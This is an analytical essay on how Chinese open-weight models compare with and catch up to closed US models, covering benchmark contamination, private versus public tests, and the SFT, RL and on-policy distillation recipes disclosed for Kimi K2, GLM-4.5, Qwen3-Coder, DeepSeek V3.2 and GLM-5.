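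Hosting is unlikely to explain CAISI's results. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, first checking that it could reproduce Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks. It used the same compressed version that Z.ai appears to serve to customers. Even so, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differed between reports, from 21 per cent in this assessment to 24 per cent in the joint report on Kimi K3 two weeks later.

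Some settings favour the closed models. CAISI tested their cyber skills with the developers' safety filters switched off, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what customers can get from them. Equal token limits also don't account for price. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. As louismegatron points out, a cheaper model can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds half the time would reach 75 per cent with two attempts. Retrying only helps if somebody can tell which attempt worked, and it doesn't help on tasks the model never solves.

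### Public tests, private tests and training for the test

The crudest way to raise a benchmark score without a matching gain in ability is contamination, in which test problems or their solutions end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident. Developers can also train on tasks built to resemble the test. Cloutier and colleagues say this is easy with public benchmarks, since a lab can make many RL environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, also thinks public tests are somewhat easier to overfit, and says the leading American labs understand better which abilities matter.

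In CAISI's tests, the best Chinese open model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25 per cent with the original R1 in January 2025 to 56 per cent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75 per cent with GLM-5.2. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI found that frontier models, closed ones included, had been trained on some of the problems. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59 per cent of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Contamination inflates scores and faulty tests lower them, so a difference of a few points near the top now means little. The scores are still useful as history, because a rise of 50 points is too large for these faults alone to explain.

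PortBench is the natural comparison because CAISI wrote it and keeps it private. Models rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. DeepSeek V4 Pro is 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scores slightly higher than DeepSeek on SWE-bench Verified but no higher on PortBench. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it scores well below the older Opus 4.6.

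It is tempting to conclude that the open developers trained for SWE-bench. CAISI's own numbers suggest caution, because a small closed model has almost the same profile:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | CTF-Archive-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32% |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 71% |

OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.4 mini on tasks like those in SWE-bench. But the simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder, or at least spreads models out more, so any model somewhat below the frontier falls further behind on it. Results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of difficult hacking challenges, support this explanation, because DeepSeek V4 Pro does badly on them even though the challenges are public.

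Perhaps, then, what matters is whether a developer was aiming at a test, whoever can see the questions. DeepSeek's report did not feature CTF-Archive-Diamond, so this test would count as one it wasn't aiming at. The results for GLM-5.2 don't fit so well. Z.ai reported no cyber scores at all, yet CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, only four months older, a smaller gap than the six months overall. (A lab may of course train for skills that it doesn't advertise.)

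The comparison of 17 benchmarks has more data on the public-private difference but does less to rule out other explanations. Third-party hosting is most likely to hurt open models on its private tests. Closed developers also had an advantage on a few of those tests. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and testing closed models over an API can expose the questions to their developers. Both problems would widen the measured gap, so its doubling from public to private benchmarks probably overstates the effect of benchmark-directed training. Hosting is unlikely to explain all of the doubling, though, because CAISI's self-hosted tests show a similar pattern.

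### A gap that opens and closes

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap moves in cycles, which a single trend line misses. In each cycle, a closed lab jumps ahead by training a model with a new method, and the other labs then work out what it did and reproduce it. They divide the history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and scale the scores so that the best result in each era is 100.

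In the first era, progress came from scaling up pretraining. In mid-2023 the best open model, Meta's Llama-2-70B, scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the first open model to pass 75.7 was Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024. On Epoch AI's index, the gap closed completely at around the same time, when Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap reopened in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. DeepSeek's R1 came within 12.1 points of o1, and its May 2025 update closed the remaining gap, eight and a half months after o1-preview. The agentic era began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

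Cloutier and colleagues conclude from this that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era. The most recent halving depends on which closed model is used for comparison. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same composite, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. Measured against GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell by about 30 per cent, from 8.5 months to six. There are also only three eras, and their boundaries were drawn after the fact.

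Catching up with the first model of an era is also a modest goal. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lambert sees little overall convergence. In February 2026, he estimated that the gap was steady at about six months and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. Both accounts can be right, since a gap that repeatedly opens and closes can have a stable average.

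### What the curves imply about cause

The cyclical account, in which the gap opens and then closes over several months, would hold whether labs caught up mainly by distillation, RL or training aimed at benchmarks. Labs relying on distillation would collect a new closed model's outputs, train on them and release their own model some months later. Labs relying on RL would learn from the closed release which tasks were now within reach, then spend those months building environments and running the training. With training aimed at benchmarks, a new kind of model makes new tests popular, and scores rise once developers have built practice tasks for them. A shorter catch-up time doesn't show which method was mainly responsible either, because labs may have become faster at any of the three.

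Kimi K2.6 overtook a closed Anthropic model, but that doesn't rule out imitation. Anthropic had already replaced that model twice, so Kimi's developer could in principle have learned from one of the newer Anthropic models.

The length of the gap also depends on whether it is measured from a model's release or from the end of its training. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. The gap in ability would be longer than the published one if it were measured from the end of training. For distillation, the release date is the right starting point because outsiders can't query a model before then, though they may learn about a method earlier through papers or staff.

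The difference between public and private results shows that some of the apparent catch-up may be specific to the public tests. Benchmark-directed training is not a third share alongside distillation and RL, because a lab that trains for a benchmark does so by imitating a stronger model's solutions to similar tasks or by running RL on them. But if DeepSeek V4 Pro was really eight months behind and not two, there is less catch-up to attribute to either method.

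Long tasks might be a better test, since a model trained only by imitation should accumulate errors over them. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2's gap grows from four months on narrow tasks to nearly seven on The Last Ones. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) reads this as a sign that open models generalise less well than closed ones. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. A lab that could not afford enough RL on long tasks would also get this result, even if it had not imitated another lab's model.

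Cyber tasks may also help test how much open labs depend on distillation. Closed developers try to block harmful answers, so labs that depend on copying should lag most on these tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits, but the other cyber results make this hard to accept as a general rule. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on cyber than overall, AISI found the cyber gap narrowing, and GLM-5.3 came near Mythos Preview on a private exploit test only months after Mythos appeared. Either the blocks let through enough to learn from, or Z.ai found another way to teach those skills. RL is an obvious candidate because a program can check whether an exploit works.

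## What Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder disclosed about their training

Benchmark scores can't show how a developer trained its model, so this section uses the developers' own accounts. In July 2025, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Coder, large open models built for agentic work. Moonshot and Z.ai published long technical reports, and Alibaba's Qwen team published a blog post. All three models have newer successors, but at the time they came within about ten points of Claude on SWE-bench Verified. All three developers combined imitation of examples with RL. To estimate how much each method contributed, we need to know when in training each was used and whose model generated the examples.

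### Kimi K2: filtered simulations, then RL

*Kimi K2* (Bai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of which are active for any one token. Its pretraining data already included documents on general knowledge and mathematics that a language model had rephrased, so that training would repeat the same content in different words. When Bai and colleagues tried this on an early version of the model, it scored 28.9 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, after training once on each of ten rephrasings, compared with 23.8 per cent after training ten times on the original text. They don't name the model that did the rephrasing, but it probably passed on less skill than a model that solves tasks would, because it had a source text to follow.

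For Kimi K2's supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used its previous model, Kimi K1.5, and several in-house specialist models to generate candidate answers, which language models or people then graded. This is internal distillation, since the answers came from Moonshot's own models. Moonshot built a separate system to generate examples of tool use.

Kimi K2's developers collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. They added over 20,000 synthetic tools by dividing broad fields, such as financial trading or robot control, into specific applications and devising tools for each. They then created thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and selection of tools. Every task came with a rubric that set out the criteria for success, including how the agent should use its tools.

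Suppose one of these agents works for a phone company and can look up accounts and change tariffs. One language model plays a customer who wants a cheaper tariff. A simulator stands in for the company's software. It returns results for the agent's tool calls, records the tariff change and sometimes makes a call fail. Another language model judges the finished conversation against the rubric, and only successful conversations go into the training data.

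For coding tasks, Bai and colleagues also ran the agent's code in real sandboxes (isolated environments) and used test suites to check whether it worked. They describe the whole system as large-scale rejection sampling. It can produce tens of thousands of examples. They report that SFT on these examples significantly improved tool use, but they give no figure.

"Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence" doesn't say which model played the agent in the simulations. Kimi K2 learned to imitate the agent's actions, so knowing which model played that role would tell us more than knowing which models played the others. It was probably one of Moonshot's own models, since the paper mentions Kimi K1.5 and in-house specialist models as sources of answers for "various tasks", but it introduces the tool-use system separately.

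In the RL stage, Kimi K2 learned from its own attempts. The software tasks came from GitHub issues and proposed code changes, with runnable tests. Moonshot's system could run over 10,000 sandboxes at once. For mathematics, science and logic, Bai and colleagues measured how often the SFT model solved each problem and chose those of moderate difficulty. RL therefore depended on the earlier imitation, because a different SFT model would have led to a different set of problems.

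The update follows the same principle as the one in SWE-Master, with a different formula. For each attempt y, training reduces

(r − r̄ − τ log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)))²

Here r is the reward for attempt y, and r̄ is the average reward of all attempts at the same problem. The model that made the attempt gave it probability p_old(y), and the model in training gives it p_new(y). The constant τ limits how far the model moves. The square is smallest when log(p_new(y)/p_old(y)) equals (r − r̄)/τ. If one of four attempts passes, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, r̄ is 1/4. Training then moves the log-probability of the passing attempt towards 0.75/τ above its old value, and that of each failed attempt towards 0.25/τ below.

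Kimi K2 judged its own creative writing and open-ended answers, which tests cannot grade, by comparing pairs of them against rubrics. Bai and colleagues first trained it to judge during SFT, on a mixture of open and in-house preference data, and kept adjusting its judgements during RL using tasks with checkable answers. This part of RL therefore used Moonshot's own model as the judge, although the open preference data may contain other models' answers or judgements.

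The RL stage also included some imitation. Bai and colleagues hand-picked high-quality examples and kept training the model to predict them during RL, so it would not forget them. Even if Moonshot had published scores from before and after RL, the difference would include the effect of these examples.

### What Kimi K2's scores say about its post-training

Bai and colleagues report that Kimi K2 scored 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt, against 72.5 for Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic's own measurement. It scored 66.1 per cent on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench and 76.5 on ACEBench, a test of tool use on which Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.2. They say that ACEBench's method of generating data inspired their own, so some of the ACEBench score may come from training on tasks that resemble the test.

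A comparison with DeepSeek V3 gives a rough idea of how much post-training added. Kimi K2 has a similar architecture, and before post-training the two models were close on several tests. Kimi K2's base model scored 26.3 per cent on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and DeepSeek's scored 24.6. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek's was slightly ahead, with 50.5 against 48.1. (Kimi K2's was well ahead on EvalPlus, a set of simpler coding tests, with 80.3 against 65.6.)

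After post-training, Kimi K2 led DeepSeek-V3-0324 on SWE-bench Verified by 15 points when each model produced a single patch through a fixed procedure, and by 27 points when the models used tools themselves. The larger lead with tools suggests that Moonshot's agent training mattered, beyond any general advantage in coding. The comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RL, because post-training included both.

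### GLM-4.5: specialists trained by RL and merged by imitation

Z.ai trained its model on large-scale synthetic agent trajectories during mid-training, before post-training began, according to *GLM-4.5* (Zeng, Lv and colleagues, 2025). The mid-training data also included a reasoning model's worked solutions to problems in mathematics, science and coding. Zeng and colleagues do not name the models that produced either kind of data or say how much of it they used. In NVIDIA's experiment, mid-training trajectories added 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but Z.ai does not report the gain from its own.

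GLM-4.5's post-training had two stages. In the first, Zeng and colleagues trained separate specialists for reasoning, agent work and general chat. They fine-tuned each specialist on a small set of examples with long reasoning, then trained it with RL. In the second stage, the specialists generated millions of examples, which the team filtered and used to train the base model. To filter them, they checked answers that had a definite solution, used reward models for subjective ones, and confirmed that tool-using trajectories had ended in the expected state. Further RL then improved instruction-following and tool calls and removed faults such as mixed languages.

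Some of the skill the merged model gained by imitation therefore came from Z.ai's own RL. In a hypothetical case, the base model scores 20 per cent on an agentic benchmark. The agent specialist reaches 40 per cent after its cold start and 65 per cent after RL, and the merged model reaches 64 per cent by imitating it. Someone comparing only the base and merged models would attribute the whole 44-point gain to SFT, even though the specialist would have scored only 40 per cent without RL.

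The agent specialist was trained with RL on web search and software repair tasks. Zeng and colleagues created search questions whose answers require facts from several websites. They generated some automatically by following chains of relations in knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts), and made others with human help by selecting material from web pages and obscuring parts of it. The reward for search tasks depended on the final answer. The software tasks came from GitHub and had tests, as Moonshot's did. A badly formatted tool call ended the attempt with a reward of zero.

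RL on long tasks is slow, so Zeng and colleagues alternated it with internal distillation. They ran RL until progress stalled or a set number of steps had passed. They then replaced the original cold-start examples with answers from the improved model, trained a new SFT model on those answers and resumed RL on harder tasks. After one round, none of the original examples remained in that dataset, but their influence could persist because the improved model had started from them. If a closed model had written the original examples, this procedure would have removed its text from the data but not everything the later models had learned from that text.

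Some of Z.ai's RL was close to imitation. In one of its two kinds of RL on function calls, the model receives the task and all the earlier steps, and must produce the next call. It earns a reward of 1 only if the call exactly matches an annotated answer, including the function's name and every parameter. This counts as RL because the model makes its own attempts, but it is rewarded only for reproducing the annotated answer. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether people or models wrote the annotations. In the other kind, the model works through the whole task, and fixed rules or a judge model decide whether it succeeded.

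Z.ai generated tool-use examples for SFT with a system much like Moonshot's. Language models devised tasks for real and simulated tools, several judge agents graded the results, and Z.ai kept only the successful trajectories. The trajectories came from "existing LLMs", which could mean earlier GLM models, another developer's open model or a closed one.

The report gives some measured gains, none of them on an agentic benchmark. Dropping the half of the SFT prompts with the shortest responses improved results in mathematics and science by 2 to 4 per cent. Training on four responses to each remaining prompt added another 1 to 2 per cent.

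Zeng and colleagues ran their RL comparisons on a smaller experimental model. In one comparison, the model moved on to very hard problems, which it had failed in all of 8 attempts but solved at least once in 512. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition kept rising, while the score of a model that stayed on moderate problems levelled off. They also say that RL on search and software tasks improved performance on other tasks, including the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, but they give no numbers.

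In Z.ai's tests, the finished GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 were almost level on SWE-bench Verified, at 64.2 and 65.4 per cent. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.5 scored 26.4 per cent and Kimi K2 only 7.9. Both developers describe RL on software tasks, but only Z.ai describes RL on web search. We would expect this pattern if RL taught GLM-4.5 to search. But the BrowseComp gap could also have other causes. GLM-4.5 can reason at length before it acts, whereas Kimi K2 was released without extended reasoning, and Z.ai may have used more search examples in SFT.

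Imitating Claude would not be an obvious way to reach that BrowseComp score, since Claude Opus 4 scored 18.8. But OpenAI's o3, which scored 49.7, was a stronger possible teacher.

### Qwen3-Coder: large-scale RL with few details

Alibaba named its own Qwen2.5-Coder as the source of some of Qwen3-Coder's generated data. The older model cleaned and rewrote the training corpus, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3 Coder is Alibaba's most agentic coding model to date*. The pretraining data came to 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 per cent of them code. The rewriting resembles Moonshot's rephrasing more than imitation of an agent, because Qwen2.5-Coder worked on text that already existed.

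In its launch post, Qwen describes two kinds of RL. The first used coding tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. Qwen says this significantly increased how often the model's code ran successfully and also helped with other tasks, but gives no figures. The second, long-horizon agent RL, had the model work through software tasks over many turns, using tools and responding to the results. Qwen built a system on Alibaba's cloud that could run 20,000 independent environments in parallel.

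That figure is the number of attempts that can run at the same time. With eight attempts per task, the system could work on 2,500 tasks at once. The figure doesn't show how many different tasks Qwen had, how long the training lasted or how much it improved the model. The hardware could also have uses other than RL. Willison describes the environments as a way to test synthetic data, although the passage he quotes from Qwen is about RL. A sandbox that runs tests can be used for both, and Moonshot used real sandboxes to filter SFT examples and to reward attempts in RL.

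*Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that Alibaba used GSPO, a modified version of GRPO, for RL. It also said that Alibaba had not yet published details of the pretraining and RL.

The European Open Source AI Index, which records how openly developers document their models, reports that Qwen3-Coder has no released base model and no description of the data behind the finished model. The research paper it lists is the general Qwen3 report from May 2025, published two months before Qwen3-Coder. There is therefore little evidence of how much SFT preceded the RL or who wrote the SFT examples.

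The scores are also harder to trace to Alibaba. Qwen claims on the model card that its results on agentic tasks are comparable to Claude Sonnet's. C# Corner's *Qwen3 Coder Agentic Coding in the World* gives a Terminal-Bench score of 37.5, and Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* lists 66.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified.

Nebius, a cloud company, also used Qwen3-Coder as a teacher. It collected about 67,000 of the model's trajectories and used such data to fine-tune two general-purpose Qwen3 models. The larger, with 235 billion parameters, scored 61.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. The smaller, with 30 billion, scored 50.3 per cent, against 50.0 for Qwen's own coding model of the same size. Nebius trained its 30-billion-parameter model by imitation, starting from a model that had already been through Qwen's general post-training. The similar scores of the two 30-billion-parameter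 models do not show how either was trained.

### No comparison of SFT and RL on agent tasks

Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai reports scores from both before and after RL on any agentic benchmark, and cleanly separating the gains from distillation and RL would take four scores. The table lists what the developers disclosed, plus two Qwen3-Coder scores from other sources.

| | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Coder |
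|---|---|---|---|
| Generated data before post-training | Unnamed model rephrased texts | Unnamed models wrote reasoning and agent trajectories | Qwen2.5-Coder cleaned and rewrote data |
| Source of SFT examples | Kimi K1.5 and in-house specialists; agent in simulations unnamed | In-house specialists; "existing LLMs" for tool use; first cold start unnamed | Undocumented |
| Judges and simulators | Unnamed for SFT; Kimi K2 judged itself on open-ended RL tasks | Unnamed | Undocumented |
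| Agent RL | GitHub tasks, over 10,000 sandboxes | Web search, GitHub tasks and function calls | Multi-turn software tasks, 20,000 environments |
| SFT and RL separated on an agentic test | No | No | RL details unpublished at launch |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8% | 64.2% | Nebius lists 66.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 25.0% | 37.5% | C# Corner gives 37.5% |

Moonshot's published ablations cover choices such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the model's architecture and the rephrased text. Moonshot also tested the base and finished models on some of the same benchmarks, which is the closest it comes to comparing training stages. Scores rose from 26.3 to 53.7 per cent on LiveCodeBench and from 48.1 to 75.1 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, but fell from 35.3 to 31.0 per cent on SimpleQA. These changes reflect SFT and RL together, and the test settings differed. None of the shared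 benchmarks tests an agent using tools.

Moonshot released Kimi K2's base model, so an outside group with enough compute could train it with SFT alone, RL alone and both. But the experiment would measure the effects of that group's data and RL system, not Moonshot's, because Moonshot did not include its SFT examples or RL tasks in the release.

The scores also leave some doubt about how large the catch-up was. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2 trails Claude Opus 4 by 6.7 points in Moonshot's report, which uses Anthropic's own figure for Opus 4, but by only 2.4 points in Z.ai's tests. Kimi K2's score is nearly the same in both reports (65.8 per cent in Moonshot's and 65.4 in Z.ai's), but Opus 4's is 72.5 per cent in Moonshot's and 67.8 in Z.ai's.

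Similar public scores also don't guarantee similar performance on other work. GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder score within about 2 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified. But when Z.ai had people direct the models through 52 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, GLM-4.5 did better than Qwen3-Coder on 42 tasks and worse on 6. It beat Kimi K2 on 28 and lost on 15. Against Claude Sonnet 4, it won 21 and lost 26. Z.ai designed and ran the test, which may have favoured its own model, but the margin over Qwen3-Coder is large. An explanation of how open models caught up on SWE-bench might therefore not apply to everyday programming.

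### Unnamed teachers, judges and simulators

When a lab doesn't name a model it used in training, the importance of the omission depends on the model's role. A teacher that writes trajectories influences the student most directly, because the student learns to imitate its actions. The important missing details are therefore which model acted as the agent in Moonshot's simulations, where Z.ai got its mid-training trajectories, cold-start examples and tool-use data, and what SFT, if any, Qwen carried out.

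A judge has a narrower influence when it only decides which attempts to keep. If a closed model picked the best 20 of 100 attempts by Kimi K1.5, Kimi K2 would still be imitating Kimi K1.5. The judge could raise the quality of the data, but it could not add a solution that none of the attempts contained. A judge would have more influence in RL, where repeated grading can gradually move the model towards outputs the judge scores highly.

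In its agent RL, Z.ai excluded text returned by the environment from the training loss, so GLM-4.5 did not learn to reproduce that text. The model could still learn habits that work better in a simulator than with real users or software, because the simulator supplies the situations in which the agent acts.

The missing names are weak evidence of external distillation. A developer that broke Anthropic's terms by training on Claude's outputs would have a good reason not to name the model, but a developer that used its own older model might also leave out the name as a minor detail. As an illustration with invented figures, if 90 per cent of developers that used a closed model left it unnamed, and 70 per cent of the others also left their judges and simulators unnamed, the omission would multiply the odds of closed-model use by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. That would raise an initial probability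 of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent.

Both reports name closed models that graded benchmark answers. Z.ai used GPT-4o to mark answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Moonshot lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the graders for FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. Readers need to know who graded a benchmark to interpret or repeat the result, so it isn't necessarily suspicious that the reports name these graders but no judge for the training data.

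Moonshot says that Kimi K1.5 and in-house specialist models wrote answers for Kimi K2's SFT, which is good evidence of internal distillation. This doesn't rule out external distillation, because other models may also have contributed, or the in-house models may have learned from a closed model. Anthropic's later accusation that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs has to be judged on separate evidence.

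The RL disclosures have a different weakness. None of the three developers says how many points agent RL added, or how much compute it used compared with SFT. RL in the 20,000 environments could have produced most of Qwen3-Coder's agent skill, or it could have refined a model that SFT had already made capable. The disclosures are still strong evidence that the developers did more than copy other models, because all three built and ran expensive systems in which their models learned from their own attempts. Moonshot and Z.ai describe their tasks, rewards and update rules, and Qwen gives the size of its system.

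## Later training reports, in which distillation and reinforcement learning are combined

The training recipes of July 2025 mostly kept imitation and RL in separate stages, although Z.ai had already merged RL-trained specialists by imitation. Within a year the two were much harder to tell apart. DeepSeek finished V3.2, in December 2025, with a long RL run on many kinds of task together. In V4, released in April 2026, it replaced that run with distillation from its own models. Each of these teachers had learned its speciality partly through RL, so RL still contributed to V4 even though the new stage was called distillation.

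### RL compute and tasks in DeepSeek-V3.2

Unlike Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, DeepSeek gave a rough figure for the compute it used for RL. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that post-training used more than 10 per cent as much compute as pretraining. One passage applies this figure to all of post-training and another to RL alone, so RL probably accounted for most of it. Liu and colleagues report that scores kept rising as they extended RL. They also say that open models do badly on hard tasks partly because their developers use too little compute for post-training.

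The agent part of this RL used about 85,000 tasks. About 50,000 were search questions, 25,000 were software repairs and 6,000 were problems solved with a code interpreter. The remaining 4,417 were general tasks in 1,827 synthetic environments. In one general task, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with spending limits that depend on the price of the second night's hotel. Such a plan is hard to find, but a short program can check it. An automated agent built the environments by collecting the data, writing the tools, and producing each task with a solution and a checking program.

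DeepSeek kept only the general tasks that its own model solved at least once in 100 attempts. On a sample of 50 of these tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was used to create them, succeeded 12 per cent of the time and GPT-5 62 per cent. GPT-5 could therefore have supplied demonstrations with far fewer attempts. But RL can work with a 12 per cent success rate. If every task had that success rate, about 64 per cent of groups of eight attempts would contain both a success and a failure.

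For the cold start, DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and examples of tool use without reasoning. To combine the two skills, it prompted the model to call tools while reasoning. The model managed this only occasionally, but RL could then reward the successful attempts. DeepSeek needed no teacher for the combined skill, but its description of the cold start doesn't include the source of the two original sets of examples, so a closed model could have contributed to either.

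Before the final RL run, Liu and colleagues used large-scale RL to train specialist models in six fields, including agentic coding and agentic search. They then used the specialists to generate training data for the final model. After training on this data, the final model performed only marginally worse than the specialists, and further RL removed the difference.

In the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, DeepSeek took V3.2 after SFT and ran RL on the synthetic tasks alone, with extended reasoning switched off. The model improved substantially on τ²-bench and on two other tests of tool use, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, though DeepSeek reports the gains only in a chart. V3.2-Exp, whose agent RL covered only search and coding, showed no such improvement, which suggests that the choice of RL tasks matters as well as the amount of RL. But the SFT model had already learned to imitate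 specialists trained by RL, so the experiment measures only what more RL adds after internal distillation, not what RL had contributed through the specialists.

### On-policy distillation, token by token

V3.2's specialists taught by writing examples for the final model to copy. In on-policy distillation the student does the writing. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* sets out the procedure:

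1. The student attempts a task, as in RL, and the training program records the probability that the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability it would have given each of those tokens at the same point. It generates nothing itself, so a single pass is enough.
3. The program sets each token's advantage to log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
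4. An ordinary RL update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

On average, the update reduces a quantity known as the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities:

reverse KL = average, over tokens the student writes, of [log p(student) − log p(teacher)]

The teacher in the earlier example gives "copy" a higher probability than "replace" in the middle of a repair, but a student might have those probabilities nearly reversed.

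| Token | Student | Teacher | Advantage if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 20% | 60% | log(0.6/0.2) = +1.10 |
| replace | 70% | 30% | log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 |
| all others | 10% | 10% | log(0.1/0.1) = 0 |

The reverse KL at this point is −(0.2 × 1.10) + (0.7 × 0.85) + 0, or about 0.37. The student will usually write "replace" and receive an advantage of −0.85 for that one token. Where the two models agree, the advantage is close to zero. In SWE-Master's RL, by contrast, every token of a failed attempt gets the same penalty.

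In a real example from Thinking Machines, a small Qwen model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan with pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. A larger Qwen model, acting as the teacher, most heavily penalizes the words that start the wrong line of reasoning. It doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the text before it.

The method also avoids the main weakness of SFT on a teacher's trajectories, since the student gets corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to. But the method can only score what the student writes. If the student almost never writes "copy", it will almost never get the +1.10. On-policy distillation therefore also needs a cold start, and Thinking Machines applies it after SFT or mid-training has made the useful tokens reasonably likely.

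### What on-policy distillation costs

Alibaba's Qwen team compared this method with RL on a small Qwen3 model, starting in both cases from a version that had already imitated a teacher's text. Thinking Machines reproduces the results:

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a teacher's text | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| The same, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
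| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation added 19.4 points on AIME and RL added 12.6, at about ten times the cost.

Thinking Machines then repeated the distillation half of this comparison. It first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from another Qwen model, QwQ-32B, which brought its AIME 2024 score to 60 per cent. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, raised it to 70 per cent. Thinking Machines extrapolated that plain SFT would have needed about two million prompts to match this. On that estimate, SFT would have used 9 times as much compute as on-policy distillation if the SFT answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. Thinking Machines took its RL figure from Qwen's report and did not run RL itself.

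Neither comparison counts the compute used to train the teacher. If the teacher acquired its skill through RL, the 1,800 GPU hours exclude that RL and cover only the transfer to a new student. The method is therefore attractive to a developer that wants to reuse the results of one large RL run, but the comparisons don't show that the developer could have skipped that run. Both experiments also tested mathematics and science questions, where an attempt is one long answer. They don't show how much compute the method would save on a repair with a hundred tool calls, where running the environments takes additional compute.

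### RL in sequence, then repair: GLM-5

Z.ai uses on-policy distillation for a different purpose. *GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT followed by three RL stages. The first, reasoning RL, covers mathematics, science, code and reasoning with tools. The second, agentic RL, covers software, terminal and search tasks. The third, general RL, trains the model to follow instructions, avoid factual errors and write naturally, using human-written answers as examples of good style.

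Z.ai ends training with what it calls cross-stage distillation, because a model that learns to write better prose in its last stage, for example, can lose some of the mathematics it learned in the first. The teachers are versions of the model saved at the end of earlier stages. The final model attempts problems from a teacher's training set, and that teacher scores every token of the attempt, using the same log ratio as above.

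This stage needs only one attempt per problem, against 32 in reasoning RL, because the teacher's probabilities replace the comparison between attempts.

Z.ai says the final distillation stage recovers skills from SFT, reasoning RL and general RL. It does not list agentic RL separately, but the general RL teacher had already been trained with agentic RL. If the final stage raises a mathematics score, it is restoring a skill that the model learned through RL and then lost. An analyst could still credit the gain to distillation, because removing that stage would lower the score.

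GLM-5's agentic RL used over 10,000 software environments, built from real bug reports and code changes in nine programming languages, and several thousand terminal environments. For the earlier SFT stage, Z.ai collected agent trajectories by running models in executable environments, then improved the data with "expert reinforcement learning and rejection sampling". A score taken after SFT but before the first official RL stage would therefore already include some benefit from RL. In describing SFT, Z.ai doesn't name the model that produced the first trajectories, and in describing mid-training, it doesn't name the source of the synthetic agent trajectories used there.

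### Several teachers for one student

Training specialists separately avoids some of the forgetting, but the developer then has to combine them. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduced multi-teacher on-policy distillation to do this. Xiaomi trains a teacher for each field, with rewards suited to that field. The student then makes its own attempts, and the teacher for the relevant field scores them. Xiaomi compares the student's scores before and after this stage with those of the best teacher, which shows how much of the teachers' skill the student absorbed but not how the teachers acquired it.

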